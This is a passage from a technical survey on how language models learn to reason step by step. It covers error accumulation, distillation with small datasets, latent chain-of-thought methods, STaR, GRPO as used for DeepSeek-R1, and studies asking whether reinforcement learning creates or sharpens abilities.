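Reinforcement learning on final answers also searches among chains, but only those the model generates, so the amount of training it needs depends on how often the model already generates a good one.

The same paper, by Magen, Joshi and Vardi, shows that the single linear predictor can simulate a circuit with polynomial overhead. In the earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues, the size grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

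### What one wrong step does to the rest

During training, a model that learns from demonstrated steps predicts each step from correct earlier ones. In use, it works from its own earlier steps, some of which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of all the steps, each measured with correct text before it. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, at most 10% of the answers are wrong. With 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

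This bound treats small and large errors the same. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) track the size of an error along the chain. In their framework, a chain is a series of smaller questions, each of which can depend on all the earlier questions and answers. To compute 7 × 26, the model answers 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42 and finally 140 + 42 = 182. A model trained only on one-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can solve the problem this way, even though it was never trained on a product like 7 × 26. In their theory, the chain helps because it replaces an unfamiliar question with familiar ones.

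The drawback is that an early mistake changes the problems the model has to solve in later steps. Suppose it calculates 7 × 2 as 15. It then correctly computes 10 × 15 = 150 and 150 + 42 = 192. The initial error of 1 has become an error of 10 in the final answer.

Two numbers describe how mistakes spread. The first, φ, limits how much the model's answer can change when the question changes slightly. The second, δ, limits how much the next question can change when earlier questions and answers change. In the simplest case, the worst-case error after K steps is proportional to

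1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

For a chain of 20 steps with δ = 1, this sum is just under 2 if φ is 0.5, so old mistakes fade. If φ is 1, the sum is 19 and mistakes add up. If φ is 1.5, it is about 4,400. The product φδ alone doesn't always determine how mistakes grow, because when δ is above 1 the sequence of questions can magnify a mistake even if the model's answers dampen it.

The cups are an example of mistakes that add up. If we apply the same swap to a correct arrangement and an incorrect one, they still differ in the same number of places, so a new mistake usually adds to the old ones.

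Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible under these conditions, and that without such limits on sensitivity, a model that is almost exactly right on every question can still have the largest possible loss. But these are worst cases, and the theory takes as given how a problem breaks down into smaller questions, which a language model also has to learn.

### Continuing past the demonstrated length

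A model may have to generate more steps than any of its demonstrations contain. Takanami and Pehlevan worked out when this succeeds in a case simple enough to solve almost completely.

The model sees L examples of an unknown linear rule with D weights and has to estimate the weights. The demonstrated steps come from gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts the estimate to fit the examples better. A one-layer attention model with a single trainable matrix learns to predict the next estimate from the examples and the current one. It doesn't see older estimates. (Takanami and Pehlevan cite Abbe and colleagues, among others, for the finding that hiding or playing down older steps can help a model with longer problems.)

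Training uses M tasks with K demonstrated steps each. Afterwards the model runs on its own output for as many steps as we like. When D, L and M are all large, the outcome depends on two ratios. One is α = L/D, the number of examples per unknown weight. The other is the amount of demonstration,

b = M(K − 1)/D.

The first step of each task doesn't count, because it starts from zero and so can't show how the update should depend on the current estimate. There are four regimes:

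| What happens in a long run | When α is above 1 | When α is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The error grows with the square of the number of steps | b below 1 | b below a first threshold |
| The error grows exponentially | Does not occur | b between the first and second thresholds |
| The error stays bounded, but the model has not learned gradient descent | Does not occur | b between the second threshold and 1/α |
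| The model reproduces gradient descent at any length | b above 1 | b above 1/α |

In the last regime, a model that has seen only K steps continues correctly well beyond them. Reaching this regime depends only on the total amount of demonstration. With 100 unknown weights and 50 examples per task, α is 0.5 and M(K − 1) has to exceed 200. By this formula, either 201 tasks with two steps each or 21 tasks with 11 steps each would be enough. Longer demonstrations can therefore make up for fewer tasks, as long as the additional steps show the model something new.

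The right-hand column has an unpleasant consequence. When each task comes with few examples, adding demonstrations takes the model from quadratic error growth to exponential growth before it gets better. With very few demonstrations, the model largely ignores its current estimate and adds nearly the same correction every time. Along some direction, its estimate follows

z_(t+1) = z_t + c,

so after 100 steps it has drifted by 100c, and the squared error grows as the square of the number of steps. With somewhat more demonstrations, the model starts to use its current estimate, but in the wrong way. The update becomes

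z_(t+1) = r·z_t + c,

with r greater than 1 in size. If r is 1.1, the drift after 100 steps is about 138,000c. A model that has half learned the procedure does more damage, in a long run, than one that has hardly learned it.

Takanami and Pehlevan then dropped the simplifications and trained all the weights of two attention models, one of them with ordinary softmax attention. In both, the error in long runs was fairly low with few demonstrations, rose steeply with a moderate number and fell again with many. They also cite a 2026 paper by Ren and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on long chains and saw performance drop before it recovered. The theory may explain that pattern, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

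Each step in this model is a vector of weights, produced by applying the same update to the same examples. Chains in words can fail for other reasons when they get long. For example, the small Transformers that lost track of arrangements on longer lists probably failed to find the next instruction. This theory doesn't cover that difficulty, because the model reads all the examples at every step.

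## Training experiments that show the model worked steps

The learners in these theories start untrained, but a language model is usually pretrained before anyone tries to teach it to write steps. Ordinary text already contains much of what the model needs to learn this.

### Facts that appear near each other

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that steps might help because text is local, meaning that each document covers a few closely connected things. In their example, an encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps no page mentions France and an oceanic climate together. If a model asked about the climate of France's capital writes "Paris" first, it only has to connect things it has seen together.

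If A affects C only through B, the probabilities can be chained:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A), summed over all values of B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through intermediate variables helps in a simple case, where the variables form a row and the training data only show neighbouring pairs. The loss in their proof also penalises overconfidence. The model that minimises this loss has no data on how two distant variables are related, so when it estimates one directly from the other, it gives every value the same probability. If it works through the variables in between, its estimate is a mixture of the true probability and that uninformed guess. For example, if the true probability of a yes is 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5, while a mixture with a weight of 75% on the truth gives 0.8.

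The researchers then tested the idea on ten random networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. Each training sample listed a variable and some of its neighbours in random order, in lines such as "X42=1". For each network, the researchers picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables and made sure that no sample contained both members of a pair. A ten-layer Transformer then had to estimate one member from the other. It did so more accurately if it first wrote down other variables and their values, without being told which variables to use, than if it answered directly. The estimates made with these intermediate steps were averaged over ten attempts.

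The benefit of steps depended on the training data. When the samples grouped mostly unrelated variables, the model had no reliable links to chain. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, steps made no real difference. Steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together, since the direct estimates were already almost perfect. Combining local samples with steps also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on full samples, including the 25 pairs, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy without steps.

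This benefit has little to do with serial depth, because ten layers are enough to follow a few links. Pengmei and colleagues found a similar benefit in their invented world, where models could follow two relations in a row for unfamiliar entities only if they wrote down the first result. The comparisons of large models fit less well, because steps hardly helped on questions about facts. Perhaps most of those exam questions were about things that texts mention together.

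### Chains further down the list

Pretraining text also contains many worked solutions, so a pretrained model may be able to write steps but not start doing so. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for such steps in models given only a question and the letter "A" to mark where the answer begins. They took the ten most probable first tokens, instead of only the top one, and let the model continue from each in the usual way.

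When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, Google's PaLM-2 gave "odd" as its top-ranked answer, which is wrong. The continuation ranked fourth began with "1964" and said that this is an even year. The model could produce the year, but its top-ranked first word led it to answer before writing the year down.

Wang and Zhou chose among the ten continuations by measuring how sure the model was of each answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then averaged the differences. In their example, a problem about the price of 16 glasses, this margin was 0.994 for the only continuation that worked through the calculation and at most 0.058 for the ones that went straight to a wrong answer. For 88 of the first 100 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the continuation with the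 largest margin contained a chain of thought.

Choosing by this margin raised the largest PaLM-2 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, without any prompt or further training. A version tuned on instructions, including many worked solutions, scored 67.8%. The pretrained model scored 75.1% when told to think step by step.

So a prompt can work without teaching the model anything about the problem, as long as it makes the first token more likely to begin a chain of steps than an answer. But Wang and Zhou's method helped less on longer problems. It raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible coin flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. They found that correct chains became hard to find once a problem took three or more steps. PaLM-2 often lost track of the state, and it tended to do arithmetic from left to right regardless of the order of operations. On such artificial tasks,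 worked examples in the prompt did seem to teach the model how to solve the problem, because it mostly copied their pattern.

### Scratchpads and worked solutions

Training can teach a model a method it lacks. In the scratchpad experiments of 2021, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Models trained to write out the digits and carries learned the task if they were large enough, and their accuracy on nine- and ten-digit numbers improved with model size. Models of up to a billion parameters trained to give only the sum did not learn the task. On evaluating polynomials, a model with 8 billion parameters got 50.7% right when trained to write out each term and 31.8% when trained to answer directly.

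Their most ambitious task was to predict what a Python program outputs. The demonstrated steps were a trace, which listed each line as it ran and the values of the variables afterwards. Here the steps did not help at first. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, a model with 137 billion parameters solved 5.1% of the test tasks with a trace and 10.3% without one. (A task counted only if the model got all three of its examples right. On single examples, the trace was slightly ahead.)

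Nye and colleagues then had the model write 17,000 more programs, ran them, and recorded what happened. Programs that failed their intended task were still useful, because their traces correctly recorded what they did. With this data, the score with traces rose to 17.3%, while the score for direct answers fell to 5.1%. Adding traces of programs from coding contests and millions of single-line examples raised the score with traces to 26.6%. Models seem to need a fair amount of data to learn long traces, but they also seem to benefit more from that data than when they are trained to answer directly.

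No program can record the steps for math word problems, so people had to write them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 problems, and paid for a written solution to each. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the 7,500 training problems and their solutions, compared with 5.2% when it was fine-tuned to give only the answer. Part of this gap may come from a calculator, which took over whenever a model wrote out a calculation in a special format and so was of little use to a model that wrote only the answer.

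Cobbe and colleagues also extrapolated from their results, estimating that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems after fine-tuning on this training set. Llama-3.1-8B, about a million times smaller, came close in Kurtulush's tests, with 73.6%. The extrapolation assumed that pretraining would stay the same, but it was one of the things that changed.

### A thousand solutions from a stronger model

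Once some models could write long, good chains of thought, they could be used for distillation, in which a stronger model answers a set of questions and a weaker one trains on its responses. In early 2025, two groups showed that distillation can work with a small number of responses.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini model write a chain of thought for each. They discarded the questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the rest, covering 50 subject areas and favoring questions with long chains. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on other sets, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and on MATH-500, whose problems are easier.

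| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

The difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single AIME problem, so the other 58,000 examples added nothing measurable. The higher score in the last row is a reason not to conclude that a thousand examples are all a model can use. But DeepSeek trained that model separately, with chains from a stronger teacher, so quantity alone doesn't explain the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match that score.

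Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 problems, which they had picked from tens of millions, and solutions that people and several models had written. The same Qwen model went from 16.5% to 57.1% on the AIME. (The two groups disagree about its starting point. Ye's group averaged 16 attempts at each problem, whereas Muennighoff's normally counted one.)

Both papers conclude that the model could already reason and that the examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result. The model already had a lot of knowledge. Before this training, it solved 84% of MATH-500, writing out steps by default, and it was an "Instruct" model that had already been fine-tuned. But it did not habitually write very long chains that check results and start again after a mistake. After training on the 817 examples, it wrote such chains,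 in one case checking whether 24 minutes was 0.4 hours.

The best evidence that pretraining matters comes from Ye and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and architecture, but its pretraining data contained less mathematics and code of good quality. It scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. The two models may differ in other ways, since each had also been through its own instruction training, but a gap of 47 points on the AIME is hard to explain without the difference in pretraining.

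This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for CoT information. The number of worked examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Pretraining has already ruled out most of them, so the learner only needs enough examples to choose among those that remain. But "activated" can suggest that the ability was already there in usable form, and the evidence for that is weaker. Muennighoff and colleagues also let the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still did not catch up with the fine-tuned model.

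### What has to be right in a demonstration

The steps do not all have to be correct. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the s1 set to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and kept the wrong ones because they cared more about the process than the result.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long chains, which brought it to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, and then tested the effect of damaging the chains. Training only on chains with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Changing half the numbers at random lowered the AIME score by 3.3 points, or one problem, while shuffling two thirds of the steps lowered it by 13.3 points, or four problems. They concluded that the structure of a chain matters much more than its content.

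Four problems out of 30 is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result makes sense for a pretrained model. Qwen could already add and multiply, and training on a few thousand faulty sums won't remove that ability. The demonstrations mainly taught it how to organise a long solution, and shuffled steps are bad examples of that. A model that learned arithmetic from the faulty sums alone would presumably do much worse. Even then, a small amount of corruption in the training data may do little harm, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

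Ye and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality levels, based on how well the steps were organised and explained and how often the solutions included self-checks. Models trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on the AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than those trained on the worst. The better solutions also led to longer responses, so length may explain some of the difference. Training on demonstrations can even lower a model's performance. When the group fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a popular public collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

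A result in *Beyond Semantics* is harder to reconcile with this. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, so the models had no pretraining to draw on. The chain for each maze was the record of a standard search algorithm solving it. They also trained models with each maze paired with the record from a different maze, which was perfectly structured but irrelevant to the question. These models found correct paths about as often as those trained on the right records, and in some cases more often on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

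The theorem about erased chains implies that a chain unrelated to its question helps the model no more than a row of dots would, so all the serial work has to fit into a single pass. Either these mazes can be solved in a single pass, perhaps with some help from the extra positions, or the models' own chains still carried some information about the maze in a form that looks wrong to us. A model that faithfully imitated swapped chains for the cups would fail on long lists, because the arrangements it wrote down would belong to a different problem.

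The two studies therefore don't contradict each other as much as their conclusions suggest. Wrong content in the demonstrations does little damage when the model can get the right content elsewhere, either from pretraining or from a single pass over the question. The demonstrations have to be correct when the model can't reach the answer without the steps and can't learn the steps anywhere else, but neither study tested that case.

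A demonstration also has to record the right things. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Supervised Chain of Thought*, make this point about prompts, but it applies to training data just as well. If the model's internal state holds m bits and each step can write down s of them, there are

m! / (s! (m − s)!)

ways to choose which ones. With 20 bits and room for three, that is already 1,140. Most of these choices leave out something that the next step needs. A chain for the cups that listed only which places each swap involves would be true on every line and quite useless.

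### Taking the steps away again

A model that could learn from worked steps and then stop writing them would save time. Nye and colleagues tested this with addition. They took a model that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained it to give the sum directly, and it did no better than a model trained without the scratchpad. They concluded that the extra information in training could not be the only reason the steps had helped.

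Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) had more success in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* by removing the steps gradually. They started with a model that wrote full chains, deleted a little from the beginning of every chain in the training data, trained until the model had adapted, and repeated this until only the question and answer were left. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training on answers did not get beyond four digits. The larger Mistral 7B solved just over half of the GSM8K problems without writing any intermediate steps.

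When only the first step is deleted, the model has to do that step internally, but the later steps still show how its result is used. Deleting the whole chain at once leaves the model with the original problem. This may be why the two results differ, although the tasks and models differed too. Gradual deletion also worked for Tsilivis and colleagues on modular addition.

Multiplication and modular addition have fast parallel solutions, so weights that solve them without written steps exist, and gradually deleting the steps during training helps find those weights. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such weights exist for the cup problem at unlimited length, however slowly the steps are deleted.

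### Latent steps trained with and without written ones

Removing the written steps reduces the model's serial depth, but a latent chain, in which each step stays a vector, keeps some of it. Does this extra depth help if the model is trained only on questions and answers?

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with GPT-2 on an enlarged version of GSM8K, in which the written steps are short calculations instead of sentences. These were the best scores:

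| Steps at test time | What training used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers only | 18.7% |
| Latent | Answers only | 18.3% |
| Latent, added a few at a time | Answers only | 18.7% |
| Latent | Written steps, gradually replaced | 31.2% |
| Latent | The same, and a decoder that recovers the written steps | 39.1% |
| Written | Written steps | 43.1% |

The latent steps did not help when the model was trained on answers alone. In the fourth row, training began with complete written solutions. A latent step then replaced the first calculation, and the model still had to write the rest. Next, another latent step replaced the second calculation, and so on. At every stage, the latent steps had to contain whatever the next written calculation needed. The third row is a control that added latent steps on a similar schedule but without any written steps, and it shows that the schedule alone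 does not help.

In the fifth row, training also required a separate decoder to reconstruct each written step from the latent vectors that replaced it. With two vectors per step, this closed more than four fifths of the gap between direct answers and written steps. The score was 34.9% when each step got only one vector.

Chen and colleagues also looked at why training on answers alone fails. The gradient from the final answer, which determines how training changes each part of the computation, mostly reached the first latent step, and very little reached the second to the sixth. The model then seems to have been limited to what the first step could do. A similar problem can occur in the staged training. Most training methods keep a running average of past gradients, and when the researchers carried this average over from one stage to the next instead of resetting it, accuracy fell from 31.2%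 to 24.7%.

The form of guidance also mattered. Pulling each latent vector towards the average of the word vectors in the written step lowered accuracy to 23.2%. A model given those averages directly could score 41.2%, so they contain most of the information needed. The model trained to produce them could not learn to do so accurately enough.

The paper also argues that accuracy is strictly bound to how much of the written steps one can recover from the latent ones. That claim is too strong, because the measure tests how well a decoder can reconstruct the written steps, and the method that did best was trained to make exactly that easy. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and the paper acknowledges that the results need checking on larger models.

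Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared several latent methods on the same data with three models:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.5% | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| Coconut | 36.5% | 15.7% | 40.0% |
| CODI | 40.9% | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.1% | 42.1% | 56.0% |
| PMPS | 44.4% | 46.7% | 56.6% |

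Coconut replaces written steps with latent ones stage by stage, and SIM-CoT uses a decoder that recovers the written steps from the latent ones. PMPS, the paper's own method, loosely matches groups of latent steps to groups of written tokens. PMPS beats written steps on GPT-2, but every latent method does much worse than written steps on the two stronger models. Written chains were weakest on GPT-2, so a good result there is weak evidence of how latent steps would do in a larger model.

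CODI still uses written steps to guide the training of its latent steps, though indirectly, even though the paper describes the latent steps as trained through the final answer alone. The same model also learns to write out steps. When it uses a latent chain instead, training pushes its vectors just before the answer to match the ones it produces there after a written chain.

Even with this guidance, the latent steps may not correspond to the steps they replace. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used CODI to train a three-layer model on a calculation that multiplies a running value by the next number in a list, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With two or three multiplications, they could read the intermediate values from the latent steps. With four or more, they could mostly read only the last one or two values.

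The model could do this because some multiplications erase most of the information about earlier numbers. If the next number is 10, the new value depends only on the old value's remainder after division by 5, so 3, 8 and 48 all lead to 31. When the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except 0 can be undone, so every earlier number still matters. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to find. The cups are like the prime case because every swap can be undone.

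Written steps can also teach a model to use filler tokens. In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) put blocks of fixed tokens after the question. In the first stage of training, the model had to write the next step of the solution after each block. A mask hid all the other written steps, so anything the model needed from earlier steps had to come through the blocks. In the second stage, it had to give only the final answer after each block. They report that GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 models trained this way matched or beat existing latent methods on GSM8K.

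Fixed tokens add no serial depth, so if they do as well as latent steps on these problems, the extra depth of latent steps can't be what helps. School word problems take so few steps that a model with a dozen or more layers can probably do them all in one pass once trained to. For that training, all of these methods need written solutions, which people or machines must produce first.

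## Training experiments that reward answers or grade steps

A model can also write the solutions itself. If it attempts a question often enough, some attempts may reach the right answer, and checking an answer takes far less work than writing a solution. Rewarding the attempts with right answers can teach the model steps nobody has shown it, as long as it gets some questions right before training.

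### Keeping the chains that reach the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on chains of thought it wrote itself. They showed it about ten questions with worked solutions, then had it write a chain and an answer for each question in a training set. They fine-tuned the original model on the chains that led to the right answer and used the improved model to write the next set of chains. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

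Questions that the model gets wrong drop out of this loop, so progress eventually stops. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer to those questions as a hint. For example, if the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, a model that has been told "grocery cart" only has to find a reason for that answer. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

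| Test | Fine-tuned on answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

GPT-J at first got almost no additions right beyond single digits. After 16 rounds of training, it scored 89.5% on additions of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% when trained on answers alone. Without hints, it learned the lengths in order and was usually poor at one length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

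A right answer doesn't guarantee a good chain. On yes-or-no questions, half of all guesses are right, so training that keeps chains with right answers also keeps many poor ones. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts to get more training data, more right answers came from wrong reasoning, and on addition the chains the model learned to write became meaningless. GPT-2 was too weak to start improving this way, even on addition.

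### Comparing attempts at the same question

STaR is close to a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the weights in the direction

E[ r · ∇ log p(chain and answer | question) ].

The average is over the model's own attempts, and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The update makes every token of a successful attempt more probable, and failed attempts contribute nothing to it.

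The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a refined version of this method at a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and was shown no worked-out steps after pretraining. The prompt required only reasoning followed by an answer. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format.

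The training method is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. For each question it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of G responses. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s, where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s their standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

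Suppose that the model answers a question about the five cups 16 times and always follows the format, so only the answers affect the advantages:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure in a group of 16 responses has a large effect on the update. But if all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16.

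The update in the fourth step increases

(1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D.

Here ρᵢ is the probability of response i under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that one lucky response can't change the model too much in a single update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for that distance. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 updates.

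All tokens in a response share one advantage, including those in wrong steps that the model later corrected. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial response. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains, because the model may later revise what it has written.

Over 10,400 updates, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Accuracy and response length both jumped after 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

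This training included no demonstrations of such chains, but the pretraining data probably contained similar ones. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, that data contained a good deal of reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek adds that this exposure lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can select the good ones.

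The starting model matters a lot. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models' responses became repetitive as they got longer. DeepSeek later had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, so size can't be the whole explanation. After about 10,000 updates, that model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, so it can't have learned its long chains from reasoning models, though it had presumably been trained on plenty of ordinary worked mathematics.

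### Why a few easy questions can decide the outcome

The table of advantages suggests that training only on hard questions may never improve the model. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues prove a version of this for a task of following arrows in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*.

One task uses two separate chains of numbers, 3→7→1→5 and 2→8→4→6. The model receives the six arrows in jumbled order, then a starting number, and must output the last number in that number's chain. From 3, the obvious response is 7, 1, 5. The model can write any numbers on the way, and it stops as soon as it writes 5 or 6. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the other, so guessing between the two ends earns the reward half the time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth, log-precision Transformer can answer directly for chains of every length, but one layer is enough if the model writes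 the intermediate numbers.

A model could wander back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching the end and still earn the same reward as one that follows the arrows.

The proof covers a one-layer Transformer with simplified attention, in which only the attention weights change during training. It also assumes some initial competence, in that the model must be more likely at the first step to follow an arrow forwards than backwards, by some fixed margin. The model must also have a minimum probability of switching to the other chain, so that it doesn't start out close to a solution.

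Let n be the length of each chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about training on final answers:

- Suppose that a share c of the training questions start within a fixed number of steps of the end. After a training time proportional to n²/(cε²), the model takes a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever a test question starts.
- Suppose that every training question starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end. The model's responses then stay almost the same as before training, for a time that grows exponentially with n.

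The first result also requires that no training questions fall between the easy ones and those a fixed fraction of n from the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues think only their proof needs this condition, since training worked without it in their experiments.

The proof depends on jumps, which are steps that change the distance to the end by two or more. After a jump, the two ends are equally likely because the task is symmetric, so the reward no longer depends on how well the model followed the arrows. If each step has a 10% chance of being a jump, an attempt that starts three steps from the end can get there without one 73% of the time. From 50 steps away, the chance is at most 0.5%, so nearly all the rewards are coin flips. Easy questions give a much clearer signal, and what the model learns from them also works on hard ones, because following an arrow is the same operation everywhere in the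 chain.

In experiments without most of these simplifications, one-layer models learned to follow the arrows and rarely took detours. On chains of 12, a model trained only on questions at most four steps from the end solved every test question up to 11 steps away.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two pretrained models with GRPO on systems of equations. Each of 15 variables is 0 or 1, and most depend on one or two others, as in x₅ = x₇ + x₁₄ modulo 2. A question's level is the number of variables on the longest path of dependencies that leads to the requested value. All tests used the hardest level, 15:

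| Levels in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 52.9% | not reported |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 96.8% | not reported |

Since every answer is 0 or 1, a score near 50% means the model learned nothing useful. The training sets in the last two rows both contain three levels, so variety alone can't explain why mixed training helps. Training on only very easy questions also failed, so the model also needs harder questions that the easy ones prepare it for.

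The effect was weaker in a small model already pretrained on chains of thought for similar problems with up to ten operations. When tested on problems with 20 operations, the model solved 43% of them at least once in 128 attempts after training only on 20-operation problems, and 85% after training on problems with 10 to 20 operations.

These tasks are an unusually bad case for answer rewards because wrong reasoning gets the right answer half the time. Lucky guesses are rare on a competition problem with a three-digit answer, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence that the reasoning was sound. But when questions are hard, most groups contain no correct answers. Easier questions should help in both cases. The theory doesn't explain where the initial preference for forward steps comes from. In a language model, it has to come from pretraining or demonstrations.

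### Does the training create an ability or sharpen one?

If rewards can help only when the model already succeeds sometimes, they may just make it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

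Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 60% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 48% and pass@256 falls to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found that, across models, the trained version was ahead at k = 1, but the base model caught up and overtook it when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain these results, because the researchers found at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved.

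They also found that the trained model's responses were about as probable under the base model as the responses the base model tends to write itself, though they checked this on only two problems. Distilled models, by contrast, outperformed their base model at every k tested, which fits the idea that demonstrations can teach a model something new.

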